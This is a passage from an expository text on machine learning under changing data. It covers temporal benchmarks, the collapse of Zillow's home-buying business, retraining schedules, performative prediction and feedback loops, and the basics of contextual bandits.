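Much of the evidence about which methods work best comes from benchmarks that split their data at random, which hides any change over time. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 data sets from popular benchmarks for tabular data. They judged that 53 might contain drift over time, but only 15 came with the dates needed for a test on later data.

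Rubachev and colleagues built a benchmark of eight industrial tables with dates, covering tasks such as loan default, house prices and grocery delivery times. For four models, they compared three splits by time with three random splits of the same size. Scores were generally worse on later data and varied more between training runs. XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, lost some of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight tables. The researchers suspect that the trees were exploiting clues about time that a random split leaks into the training set.

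The ranking of methods changed, though mostly below the top. An ensemble of simple neural networks had the best average rank on the time-ordered tests, 2.4, followed by the three main boosted-tree programs at 2.9 to 3.4. Two models that make predictions by looking up similar past cases fell the most. They had clearly beaten boosted trees on earlier benchmarks, but ranked 5.6 and 6.0 here, behind a plain neural network. This may be because old cases become less useful for prediction as time passes, although the tables also had many more features than usual. A firm that chose boosted trees based on a random split would therefore still have a good method, but would overestimate how well it would perform.

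How far scores fall depends on the problem. Rubachev and colleagues cite an average drop of 20% on Wild-Time, a benchmark of five data sets that change over time. However, the benchmark was not designed around business tables.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) tests 19 types of model on 15 yes-or-no tasks, with larger and more abrupt shifts. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were generally also more accurate on shifted data. Accuracy on familiar data and the change in label frequency together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. No model consistently beat the standard ones. Methods designed to correct for label shift did not close the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted data, which suggests that label frequencies changed for reasons that the label-shift assumption rules out.

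### How quickly a model ages

Some simple arithmetic shows what controls the ageing of a model. Suppose the invoice company estimates what share of a certain type of invoice customers will pay late. It uses the last m months of complete records, with n invoices in each, and the newest complete month is d months behind. The true share p moves steadily in one direction by δ a month. The expected squared error of the estimate is then roughly:

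$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,m} \;+\; \delta^2\left(d + \frac{m+1}{2}\right)^2$$

The first term is noise, which falls as the company uses more months. The second is staleness, which grows with the average age of the records. With a share of about 10% and 1,000 invoices a month, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is:

| | Share moves 0.5 points a month | Share moves 0.05 points a month |
|---|---|---|
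| Best number of months to train on, if labels are up to date | 2 | 8 or 9 |
| Typical error with that window | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Typical error if labels arrive two months late | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Typical error if nobody retrains for a year | 6.8 points | 0.9 points |

When the share moves fast, training on more months of data can make the estimate worse. A company that trained on the last twelve months would have a typical error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.0 if it used only the last two. If labels arrive two months late, the error could not fall below 1.5 points, even with millions of invoices a month.

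The company could remove most of the staleness by measuring the trend and extending it forward. But if the trend then stops, the forecast will be wrong by the full amount the extension added.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, is best known for the Zestimate, its automatic estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing Zillow Offers and cutting about a quarter of its staff.

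Zillow's plan to buy and resell homes depended on forecasting prices accurately "three to six months into the future", chief executive Rich Barton and chief financial officer Allen Parker wrote in a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire. The company had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home. On an earnings call the same day, it reported a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and said it expected a loss of 5–7% in the fourth (Zillow Group, 2021). Its press release reported a $304 million write-down on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for.

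A wrong forecast for the whole market could hurt Zillow more than the Zestimate's errors on individual homes, because individual errors largely cancel out while a market error affects every home in the same direction. According to The Real Deal's *What happened at Zillow* (2021), the Zestimate's median error was 1.9% for homes on the market but 6.9% for the unlisted kind that Zillow Offers bought. If the errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 10%, the average error over the 9,680 homes that Zillow bought in the third quarter would be about 0.1%. But suppose Zillow pays $300,000 for a home, expecting prices to rise 2% a month for four months, and they rise only 0.5% a month. The home will sell for about $306,000 instead of $325,000. The difference is about 6% of the purchase price, three times the margin that Zillow had allowed itself.

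Parker said on the call that Zillow's forecasts did not keep up with rapidly rising prices in the first half of 2021. He said that prices kept rising in the second half, but much more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid too much. This was concept shift, because the same house with the same features now had a different resale price.

Other companies in the same business also did badly. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* found that the median markup on homes resold by such companies fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. That median includes Zillow's own sales, so if Zillow did worse than its competitors, the figure somewhat overstates how badly they did.

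Another problem was which sellers accepted the offers. Amit Seru, a finance professor, explains in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that an algorithm offers an average price for homes that look alike in the data, which appeals most to owners whose homes have hidden flaws. Suppose a group of homes look identical in the data, but half are worth $320,000 and the other half have damp walls and are worth $280,000. An offer of $300,000 is right on average, but if only the owners of the damp homes accept, the company loses $20,000 on every home it buys. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult*, concluded from the companies' purchases that making quick offers means losing information about features that are hard to put into an algorithm.

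Selection also happens over time. Suppose that in one month offers are 5% too low and 100 owners accept, and in another they are 5% too high and 900 accept. The average error across the two months is zero, but the company overpays by 4% on the average home it buys. A test on ordinary sales would miss this, because those homes change hands whatever the model predicts. Zillow bought only from the roughly 10% of serious sellers who took its offer, according to the shareholder letter and Swanson's *Zillow Offers Shuts Down*. But even in the profitable second quarter, owners knew more about their homes than Zillow did, so hidden flaws alone can't explain the swing to a loss.

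Managers' decisions made the losses larger. Parker said that after a good first quarter the company chose to buy faster, even though its forecasts were lagging behind the market. Investors suing Zillow also allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% under a programme called "Project Ketchup", according to a 2024 court order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington). An increase of that size could turn a small profit into a loss even if every forecast were right. No court has tested the claim, and Law360 lists the trial for September 2027.

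Zillow also bought homes faster than it could renovate and sell them. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter. Each delay pushed the sale to a later date, for which the forecast was less reliable. Zillow Group's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to the American stock market regulator, lists capacity constraints and other operational problems alongside unpredictable prices as reasons for closing.

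These causes are hard to separate exactly. The median markup fell by about 5 percentage points, which suggests that the market accounts for a large part of Zillow's 12-point swing. But the two numbers measure different things in different quarters, and some of the remainder probably comes from Zillow's decision to buy so many homes at the worst time. Barton said on the call that Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. He closed the business because it would have had to grow 10 or 20 times larger to compete, and at that size another bad forecast might have threatened the whole company.

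Retraining could not have helped with the homes Zillow bought that summer. It would have required their resale prices as labels, and Zillow learned most of those prices only after it had bought thousands more homes.

### Monitoring and retraining

A firm can watch for shift at several points, but the earliest signs are the least conclusive. The features and scores of new invoices are available immediately, so the invoice company can see on the first day that more invoices are going to new customers or that scores have suddenly risen. Neither sign shows whether customers with the same features have started to pay differently.

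To detect such a change, the company needs outcomes, and these take time. Suppose that from 1 December customers pay 12% of invoices more than 30 days late, while the model predicts 10%. With 1,000 invoices a month, the standard error of the monthly share is about 1 point, so one full month is just enough to notice the gap. But the last December invoices don't have a label until 2 March, and by then the company has issued another 2,000 invoices using the old model.

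An earlier, rougher label can shorten the wait. The company knows after 36 days whether an invoice is more than 5 days late, and a lender can see whether a borrower missed the first payment long before the loan ends. These are proxy labels, so the firm should periodically check that they still predict the outcome it cares about.

The simplest schedule is to retrain at fixed intervals, such as monthly. A firm can also retrain when the gap between predicted and actual outcomes passes some limit, which saves work but requires it to monitor the gap. With either schedule, it should test the new model against the old one on the most recent complete months before switching, because a model trained on a short window may have learned mostly noise. Choosing a method with more stable error also helps a little, because the firm can more easily tell whether a change in score comes from the market or from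 the training run. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0004 for XGBoost's error on TabReD's house prices, compared with 0.0043 for one of the better neural networks.

Retraining can learn only from the new labels, so it can't supply outcomes for applicants a lender refused. It can make things worse if the model's own decisions are causing the shift, and it can't anticipate a sudden change. When conditions could change before new labels arrive, the business has to protect itself by limiting how much it risks on the model's predictions. Zillow might have limited its purchases in each city until enough of its earlier homes had sold, though it would have grown more slowly.

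### Where regular retraining is enough

For many of the commercial successes that Ng lists, shift is a routine maintenance problem because new labels arrive before the relation between features and labels has moved far. If the relation moves 0.5 points a month and labels arrive within a day, the firm is less than 0.02 points behind. Clicks and spam reports arrive almost at once, and a shop learns each evening what it sold that day, so the training data change along with the relation and the method still works.

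A firm can estimate whether its task belongs in this group by replaying its history. For each past month, it compares a model trained on the labels available then with one trained on up-to-date labels. If the two do about equally well on the following month, the delay is harmless and a regular schedule is enough. But the replay covers only the kinds of change in the firm's records. Barton said that Zillow had tested its plan on historical data with countless simulations, but that history did not include a pandemic followed by the fastest rise in home prices on record.

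Temporary prediction errors also do much more harm in some tasks than in others. If people suddenly change what they click on, an advertising platform ranks some ads badly until the next update. When Zillow's forecasts of house prices were wrong, the company had to sell thousands of houses.

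## When predictions change what they predict

The rival hotel, the recession and the slowdown in house prices changed a firm's data from outside, but a firm's own model can change its data too. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and calls predictions performative when decisions based on them influence the outcome.

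The worry is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people would act on any forecast that had enough authority and reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, tell this history and point out that the usual theory of machine learning left the problem out, because it assumes the data distribution stays the same whichever model the firm uses.

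### A lender that raises its own default rate

Suppose a lender's applicants all have the same features, and 6% of them default if they pay its lowest interest rate. The lender charges more when the predicted risk is higher, and every extra point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the default rate. If q is the prediction, the default rate is:

$$r(q) \;=\; 0.06 + 0.4\,q$$

The lender made all its old loans at the lowest interest rate, so its first model predicts that 6% of borrowers will default. Once the lender sets interest rates using that prediction, 8.4% default. After retraining on the new loans, the model predicts 8.4%, and when the lender sets rates again, 9.4% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction settles at 10%.

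At that point the model looks perfectly calibrated, because it predicts a 10% default rate and 10% of borrowers default. Yet four in every 100 borrowers default only because of the interest rate the model led the lender to charge.

The model is not the most accurate one available. Its expected squared error (without the factor of ½) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the lender predicted zero risk for everyone and charged the lowest interest rate, 6% would default and the error would be 0.06. Predicting zero underestimates the average default rate, but it leads to nearly everyone repaying, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

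### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues describe such cases with a distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and labels that results from using that model. For the lender, θ is just the prediction q. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

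There are two natural things to look for. A stable point is a model that has the smallest loss on the data it causes, so retraining returns the same model. An optimal point is the model with the smallest performative risk of all:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] \qquad\quad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

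The lender's stable point is 10% and its optimal point is zero. If the model did not affect the data, both would equal the ordinary supervised learning solution.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never count against it. They split performative risk into two parts to show why. Let φ be the model in use now and θ a possible replacement:

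$$PR(\theta) \;=\; \underbrace{\text{Risk}\big(\theta, D(\phi)\big)}_{\text{fit to current data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{Risk}\big(\theta, D(\theta)\big) - \text{Risk}\big(\theta, D(\phi)\big)}_{\text{gain or loss from moving the data}}$$

Suppose the lender is at its stable point and considers predicting zero. On its current loans, 10% of which default, this would raise the error from 0.09 to 0.10. After the switch, the error would fall to 0.06. A held-out test measures only the error on current loans, so it would lead the lender to reject the better model.

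They call improvement in the first part learning and improvement in the second part steering. A model can steer by exaggerating. Suppose that, without any influence from a platform, viewers finish 70% of one kind of video and 30% of another. But they are a little more likely to finish what the platform promotes, so for each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the true rate moves 0.2 points in the same direction. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match the true rates exactly. The smallest error comes from predicting 83% and 17%, although viewers would then finish 77% and 23%. The exaggeration reduces the error because it makes viewers' behaviour easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give a version of this example with biased coins.

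The optimal point minimizes prediction error, but a lender wants to make a profit. If it earns $200 on a repaid loan at its lowest rate and loses $1,800 on a default, as before, a rise in defaults from 6% to 10% costs it an average of $80 a loan. The higher interest rate is then worth charging only if it brings in at least $89 more from each borrower who repays. Neither the stable point nor the optimal point is enough to determine whether it does.

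Finding an optimal model is also much harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a firm can check for stability by retraining once on its current data and seeing whether the model changes. To check that a model is optimal, the firm would have to know what data every other model would have led to.

### When retraining settles down

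Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if three quantities are in the right proportion.

- Sensitivity, ε, is how far the distribution moves when the model changes by one unit. They measure the move by the earth mover's distance, the smallest amount of probability that has to shift multiplied by how far it shifts. For the lender, ε is 0.4.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. The slope of the squared loss is 2(q − y), so changing y from 0 to 1 changes it by 2, and β is 2.
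- Strong convexity, γ, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. For the squared loss, γ is also 2.

If G(θ) is the model that results from retraining on the data θ causes, the theorem says:

$$\|G(\theta) - \theta_{\text{stable}}\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{stable}}\|$$

When εβ/γ is below 1, there is only one stable point, and each round of retraining moves the model closer to it. For the lender, the ratio is 0.4 × 2 / 2 = 0.4. Its successive predictions of 6%, 8.4% and 9.4% are 4, 1.6 and 0.6 percentage points short of the stable point, 10%, so the gap shrinks to about 0.4 times its previous size with each round.

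If borrowers react three times as strongly, the 0.4 becomes 1.2 and the predictions keep rising with each retraining. The first four models predict default rates of 6%, 13%, 22% and 32%, and the eighth predicts 99%. After that, the model predicts that everyone will default and everyone does, so its error is zero. No other model is as accurate, but the lender loses money on every loan.

The theorem needs all its conditions. When the loss is linear instead of strongly convex (bowl-shaped), Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however little the data change in response to the model. A neural network's loss is usually not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem does not directly cover the large models used in search and advertising. Later work, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey, relaxes this condition by measuring changes in the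 predictions instead of the weights.

Another of their theorems shows that stable and optimal points lie close together when ε is small. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is loose, since for the lender it allows a gap of 40 percentage points when the real gap is 10.

### Where the output re-enters the data

The lender's model affects the label, while other models affect who is in the data or what the firm records about them. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by where a decision feeds back into the system.

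| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which people turn up | A voice assistant understands non-native speakers badly, so they stop using it and its new training data come from native speakers |
| Individual | What people are really like | A news service recommends articles that shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the firm records about them | The time a user spends on an item depends on whether the platform recommended it |
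| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender sees repayment only for the loans it approved |
| Outcome | The label itself | A higher interest rate causes a default |

Several loops can run at once, and they can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it.

The fix depends on the type of loop. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender might deal with the outcome loop by making the interest rate a feature and predicting default at a given rate. This requires past loans in which similar applicants paid different rates. Otherwise the lender can't separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the other features, just as the hotel couldn't separate the effect of high prices from that of festivals. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the separation is possible if past predictions were partly random or came in steps. A lender with three rate bands, for instance, can compare applicants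 just on either side of a boundary. The lender also needs its old predictions, which many firms don't keep.

With the voice assistant, no formula will help. The people who left produce no data, and the remaining users may be perfectly satisfied.

Some feedback loops make a prediction self-defeating, and others make it self-fulfilling. Fybish and Susnjak (2026) contrast two hospital models in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and a high score prompts follow-up care that keeps them out of hospital. The other predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

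A phone company's churn model can undermine its own predictions in the same way. If the company's discounts work, the customers the model scored as risky stay, and their records are labelled "stayed". A model retrained on those records without knowing who got a discount will learn that such customers are safe. The company will stop sending them offers, and they will start to leave again. A useful warning system should look less accurate over time, because acting on its warnings prevents the outcomes it predicted. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes this point about Wisconsin's school dropout warnings, whose scores were accurate but had no effect on pupils' outcomes.

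### Position and exposure

The best measurements of a performative effect come from search engines. People click on the top result partly because it is at the top, an effect researchers call position bias. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results during people's ordinary searches. Over five months they collected about 57,000 queries from more than 80 people.

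When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks. When it moved down two places, it lost more than 50%. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss was 66%, averaged over the kinds of search where such boxes normally appear. The effect on Bing was larger but less certain, because the participants rarely used it. The extension chose the arrangement at random for each search, so the ranking must have caused the difference, though the eighty volunteers may not be typical of all users.

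Suppose every page loses 42% of its clicks when it is ranked second instead of first. That is enough to lock in a bad ranking. If page A is first, it might get 30 clicks per 100 searches. Page B is better and would get 45 if it were first, but in second place it gets only 26. A model trained on raw clicks will therefore keep A on top. To overtake A, B would have to get at least 72% more clicks than A in the same position.

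The platform can correct for this by dividing B's clicks by 0.58, which gives back the 45. But it has to know the 0.58, and the surest way to learn it is to swap some results at random, as the extension did.

Paid results show a similar pattern. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study of search advertising, in which an ad got 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the top slot than in the next one, or about 21% of the lower slot's average click rate. Google and other platforms that order ads by predicted clicks therefore help produce the clicks they predict.

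A platform can also fail to correct an early mistake if it collects data only on the videos it promotes. Suppose it shows two new videos to ten viewers each and then promotes whichever did better. On average, 50% of viewers would finish video A and 55% would finish video B. There is about a one-in-four chance that four or fewer of B's ten viewers finish it. If that happens and A does better in its own trial, the platform promotes A. As more people watch A, its observed completion rate will approach 50%, which is still above B's 40% or less, so the platform never shows B again and never finds out that it was better.

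Promotion may also change what viewers like. A log of viewing times can't be used to distinguish a viewer who has come to prefer cooking videos from one who watches them because nothing else is on offer. Pagan and colleagues separate these two feedback loops in theory, but illustrate them only with a simulated news recommender and simulated readers. The experiment on search results measured only the immediate effect of an arrangement on clicks, with no retraining, so it can't show how far a real platform drifts over months.

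### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A route forecast can make itself wrong by changing which road drivers take. Suppose 1,000 drivers leave a concert. The main road takes 40 minutes. The back road takes 20 minutes when empty, plus a minute for every 20 cars on it. If a navigation app tells everyone that the back road takes 20 minutes, all 1,000 take it and the drive lasts 70 minutes. If the app then uses 70 minutes as its forecast for the next concert, nobody takes the back road, so it would take only 20 minutes. If the app keeps updating its forecast this way, the forecast alternates between 20 and 70 minutes and is wrong every time.

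This case has no stable point because all the drivers switch at the same moment. In the 1950s, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why when the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1. Plotting the outcome against the forecast gives an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right side, which must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point, the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

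Suppose, then, that drivers respond more gradually. When the forecast for the back road is 20 minutes, 600 drivers take it, and ten fewer take it for each extra minute in the forecast. With 600 drivers, the drive takes 50 minutes. Successive forecasts are 20, 50, 35 and 42.5 minutes, and they converge on 40. At that forecast, 400 drivers take the back road, and it takes exactly as long as the main road.

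*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as well known that drivers avoid predicted jams, but much of the research it cites for this comes from game theory, not from experiments on live apps.

### Customers who adapt to a score

A lender's applicants may also learn what the model rewards. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 650, approval is worth $300 to an applicant, and applicants can spend $10 to raise their score by one point without becoming more likely to repay. Everyone with a true score between 620 and 650 will pay to reach 650. If the lender anticipates this, it can raise its threshold to 680, which puts approval out of reach for everyone below 650. But then an applicant with a true score of 660 has to spend $200 to get a loan that the lender wants to make. Researchers call such costs the social burden.

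Computer scientists call this setting strategic classification. The usual model assumes that each person chooses new features x′ to get the best score after subtracting the cost of the change:

$$x' \;=\; \arg\max_{x'} \; f_\theta(x') - c(x, x')$$

Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of performative prediction, so their theorem gives the conditions under which retraining can keep up with the applicants. They also simulate it with real credit records, but they calculate the applicants' reactions from a formula in which the benefit rises steadily with the score and the cost rises with the square of the change. For each feature that can be changed, every applicant therefore makes the same adjustment. All scores shift equally, so the ranking stays the same and the lender only has to move its threshold. Real applicants differ in money, time and knowledge of the system, and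 the ranking becomes less accurate when only some of them adapt.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also criticize the standard model for assuming that everyone is perfectly rational and knows the predictive model exactly. It predicts sudden jumps in behaviour, such as applicants crowding at exactly 650, that often don't match reality. Its conclusions are also fragile, since stable points can disappear if even a small share of people do not adapt.

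Some adaptation is welcome, since an applicant who pays off a debt to raise a score may really be more likely to repay. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider strategic changes harder to fix than the interest-rate effect, because these changes break the correlations the model learned.

Customers can also act together. In a result that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a group adds an unusual signal to its data so that the firm's model learns to link the signal with an outcome the group wants. If the group is a share α of the training data and a share ξ of ordinary cases would carry the signal anyway, the plan works with a probability of at least:

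$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi$$

Suppose 1% of the sellers on a marketplace add the same rare phrase to their listings and arrange for friends to buy the items. If the phrase would otherwise appear in one listing in 1,000, a model trained on the marketplace's data to predict sales will class a new listing with the phrase as a likely sale at least 90% of the time. This figure assumes that the model fits its data as well as possible, and a marketplace that looks for fake purchases would be harder to fool.

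### Learning from data the model has changed

The theorem on retraining assumes that the firm sees everyone who reacts, but usually it has only a sample. Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on a model's error on new cases when the sample, the wider population, or both have reacted to the model. These limits hold with high probability, whatever form the reaction takes, as long as small changes in the model cause small changes in the data.

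In the ordinary theory, such a limit shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Here it does so only if the share of people in the sample who react also shrinks towards zero. If 3% react in both a sample of 1,000 and a sample of a million, the extra data remove the sampling error but not the error due to the reaction.

The researchers illustrate this with German labour market records. Among 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, had at least one feature change within 14 days. The limit on the gap between the model's training error and its error on the population is 0.30 in logistic loss, of which 0.01 comes from sampling and 0.29 from the reaction. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a logistic loss of 0.69, so the limit is not very reassuring. It is a worst case, though, and the actual gap could be smaller. The records don't include any predictions, so nobody knows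 how many of the 1,816 people had a feature change because of a prediction.

In the worst case, people's reactions make the predictions accurate in the sample but wrong in the wider population. During a trial, drivers in San Francisco might do what a new routing app forecasts, and drivers in the rest of the Bay Area might then do the opposite. The company would have tested its app on the drivers most likely to make its forecasts accurate.

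They advise a firm that retrains on such a sample to keep the model it fitted before anyone reacted, and to use the later rounds only to estimate how many people will react. This gives the tightest guarantee but not always the best model. For example, if the lender's trial customers react the same way its other customers will, the retrained prediction of 8.4% will be closer to the truth than the original 6%.

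A firm that knows how people react can do much better. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) covers cases in which the chance of a label changes in proportion to the model's output, as in the lender's formula. It shows that a firm can then work out a model's performative risk from its old data. For the lender, the expected squared error of any prediction q is:

$$PR(q) \;=\; 0.06 + 0.28\,q + 0.2\,q^2$$

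This is smallest at q = 0, which the lender can work out without making any loans at a higher rate. But to write the formula it needs the 0.4, which it can't estimate from its old loans because they all had the same rate.

Missing labels are another difficulty, because a lender can retrain only on the applicants it approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that retraining on approved cases can end as far from the stable point as the set of possible models allows, even if nobody reacts to the model. In its example, 90% of applicants are one type and 10% are another, and all of them would repay. The model has a single weight, which can only raise the rarer type's score and lower the common type's. If the lender had every applicant's label, the best weight would be zero, and it would approve everyone. But if it starts with any weight above zero, it approves only the rarer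 type. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum, and the lender keeps rejecting the other 90% of applicants, who would also have repaid.

The example shows that the problem is possible, but it is too extreme to show what usually happens. A model that could also raise everyone's score at once would avoid the problem.

The proposed repair assumes a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and trains against the worst case within it. This keeps the model within a known distance of the stable point. In a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants a round and 400 rounds, it came closer to the stable point than the other practical methods. Reusing loans from earlier rounds barely improved on plain retraining, because those rounds lacked the same labels. The range depends on how quickly repayment can vary between similar applicants, which can't be determined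 from approved loans alone. When the researchers set that figure up to 50% too high or too low, the distance to the stable point varied from 0.16 to 0.28, but the loss was the same to three decimal places.

### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

A firm might object that its predictions barely influence anyone. The lender's formula partly supports this objection, because repeated retraining doesn't turn a weak effect into a strong one. If s, the strength of the effect, replaces the 0.4 in the formula, the default rate settles at 0.06/(1 − s). With s at 0.05, that is 6.3%, which one round of retraining is enough to reach. The danger lies in effects that are already fairly strong, as when s is 0.9 and the rate settles at 60%.

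Many commercial models have almost no influence on what they predict. Classifying a metal part as defective from a camera image doesn't make it defective, and a small shop's forecast of umbrella sales doesn't change the weather. Competition also limits the effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithm, and report a theorem that this power limits what the firm can gain by steering that behaviour. In a simple economic model, performative power falls to zero with just two firms offering interchangeable services, because customers can switch.

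The strength of the lender's feedback loop is also unknown. Perdomo and colleagues offer the interest-rate story as a simplified example, and the 0.4 used here is invented. A lender could measure the strength with a randomised test. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses such tests during data collection to detect, before a firm deploys a model, whether predictions affect a yes-or-no outcome. The lender could charge 4,000 random applicants its lowest rate and another 4,000 the rate it would set for a 6% risk. If the strength is 0.4, the default rates will differ by 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.1. If it is 0.05, they will differ by 0.3 points, which the test would probably miss, but an effect that small would hardly affect the lender's forecasts.

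Besides checking a model's accuracy, practitioners can rate how strongly it affects outcomes and how much harm that could do, as Fybish and Susnjak propose. A weak effect on whether doctors continue treatment deserves more attention than a strong effect on which song plays next.

The reply is least convincing for large platforms. In the search experiment, moving a result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and Google sets the order of results on every search. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues built their experiment around an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of a rival shopping site's traffic, assuming that 80% of the site's search visitors come through Google and that 70% of those arrive while it is among the top two results.

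Much of the money made from supervised learning has come from search and advertising. Models in both fields train on clicks, and whether someone clicks a link depends partly on where the platform put it.

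## Trying actions and learning from the results

Researchers measured how much a page's position affects its clicks by swapping some results at random. The hotel's coin toss and the lender's random approvals also worked because they were random. These were one-off tests, after which the firm could go back to deciding as before. A firm can also keep a little randomness in its decisions permanently and record the probability of every choice. This is the best argument for Ng's view, because the randomised records show, at least on average, what other choices would have led to, which old records rarely do. Ordinary supervised learning can then use the randomised records.

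### One visible result per customer

Suppose an online shop can show each visitor offer A, B or C. It knows a few features of the visitor, such as whether she has bought before, and after picking an offer it sees whether she buys. Computer scientists call this repeated choice a contextual bandit. The features are the context, and "bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine whose payout a gambler can learn only by pulling the lever.

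In ordinary supervised learning, the label shows how good every possible answer would have been. If people marked an email as spam, "spam" was right and "not spam" was wrong. But if a visitor buys after seeing offer B, the shop doesn't learn what she would have done after seeing A or C. Beygelzimer and Langford (2008), in *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels*, treat this missing information as the critical difference from supervised learning.

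A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action for each set of features. Its value is the average reward it brings:

$$V(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\pi(x)}\big]$$

Here r_a is the reward that action a would bring, which for the shop is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. Regret is the reward a firm gives up over T customers by not using the best policy, π*, from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r_t(\pi^*(x_t)) - r_t(a_t) \,\big]$$

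If the best policy would have made 800 sales to 10,000 visitors and the shop made 750, its regret is 50.

Suppose 5%, 8% and 6% of visitors would buy if shown offers A, B and C. A shop that always picks at random sells to 6.3% of visitors, which is 1.7 fewer sales per 100 than if it always showed B. A shop that tries each offer on 20 people and keeps the winner may well settle on A or C, losing 3 sales per 100 with A or 2 with C. A good method explores, meaning it sometimes takes an action that doesn't look best in order to learn its result, but it explores less as it learns. Its regret per visitor then falls towards zero.

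### Valuing a policy that nobody has used

Suppose the shop normally shows offer A but shows B to a random 10% of visitors. Of 1,000 visitors, 100 see B and 8 of them buy. Each of the 100 represents ten visitors, so each purchase counts ten times. The shop can expect about 80 purchases per 1,000 visitors if it shows B to everyone.

Dividing 8 by 100 gives the same answer, but the weights also work for policies that treat visitors differently. Here are the same 1,000 visitors in two groups:

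| | Saw A | Bought | Saw B | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 returning visitors | 360 | 36 | 40 | 6 |
| 600 new visitors | 540 | 27 | 60 | 2 |

The shop is considering showing B to returning visitors and A to new ones. It keeps only the records where the visitor happened to see what the new policy would have shown. The 6 purchases by returning visitors count ten times each, which makes 60. The 27 purchases by new visitors count 1/0.9 times each, which makes 30. The policy would therefore sell to 90 visitors in 1,000, or 9%, compared with 7% for always showing A. The shop has never used this policy. In symbols, if p_i is the probability that visitor i had of seeing the offer a_i that she saw, the estimate is:

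$$\hat V(\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i)=a_i]}{p_i}\; r_i$$

A lender can weight approved borrowers the same way, but the shop doesn't have to estimate the probabilities because it set them itself.

The shop can use one log to estimate the value of any number of policies, as Ascarza's two retention trials showed. To cover 1,000 policies at once, it needs margins of about 4.1 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, which makes them only about twice as wide. But the margins are already wide when there are few visitors. With 1,000 visitors, the margin on the 8% for offer B is more than 5 points, and it takes 100,000 visitors to reduce it to about half a point.

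### Combining the weights with a model

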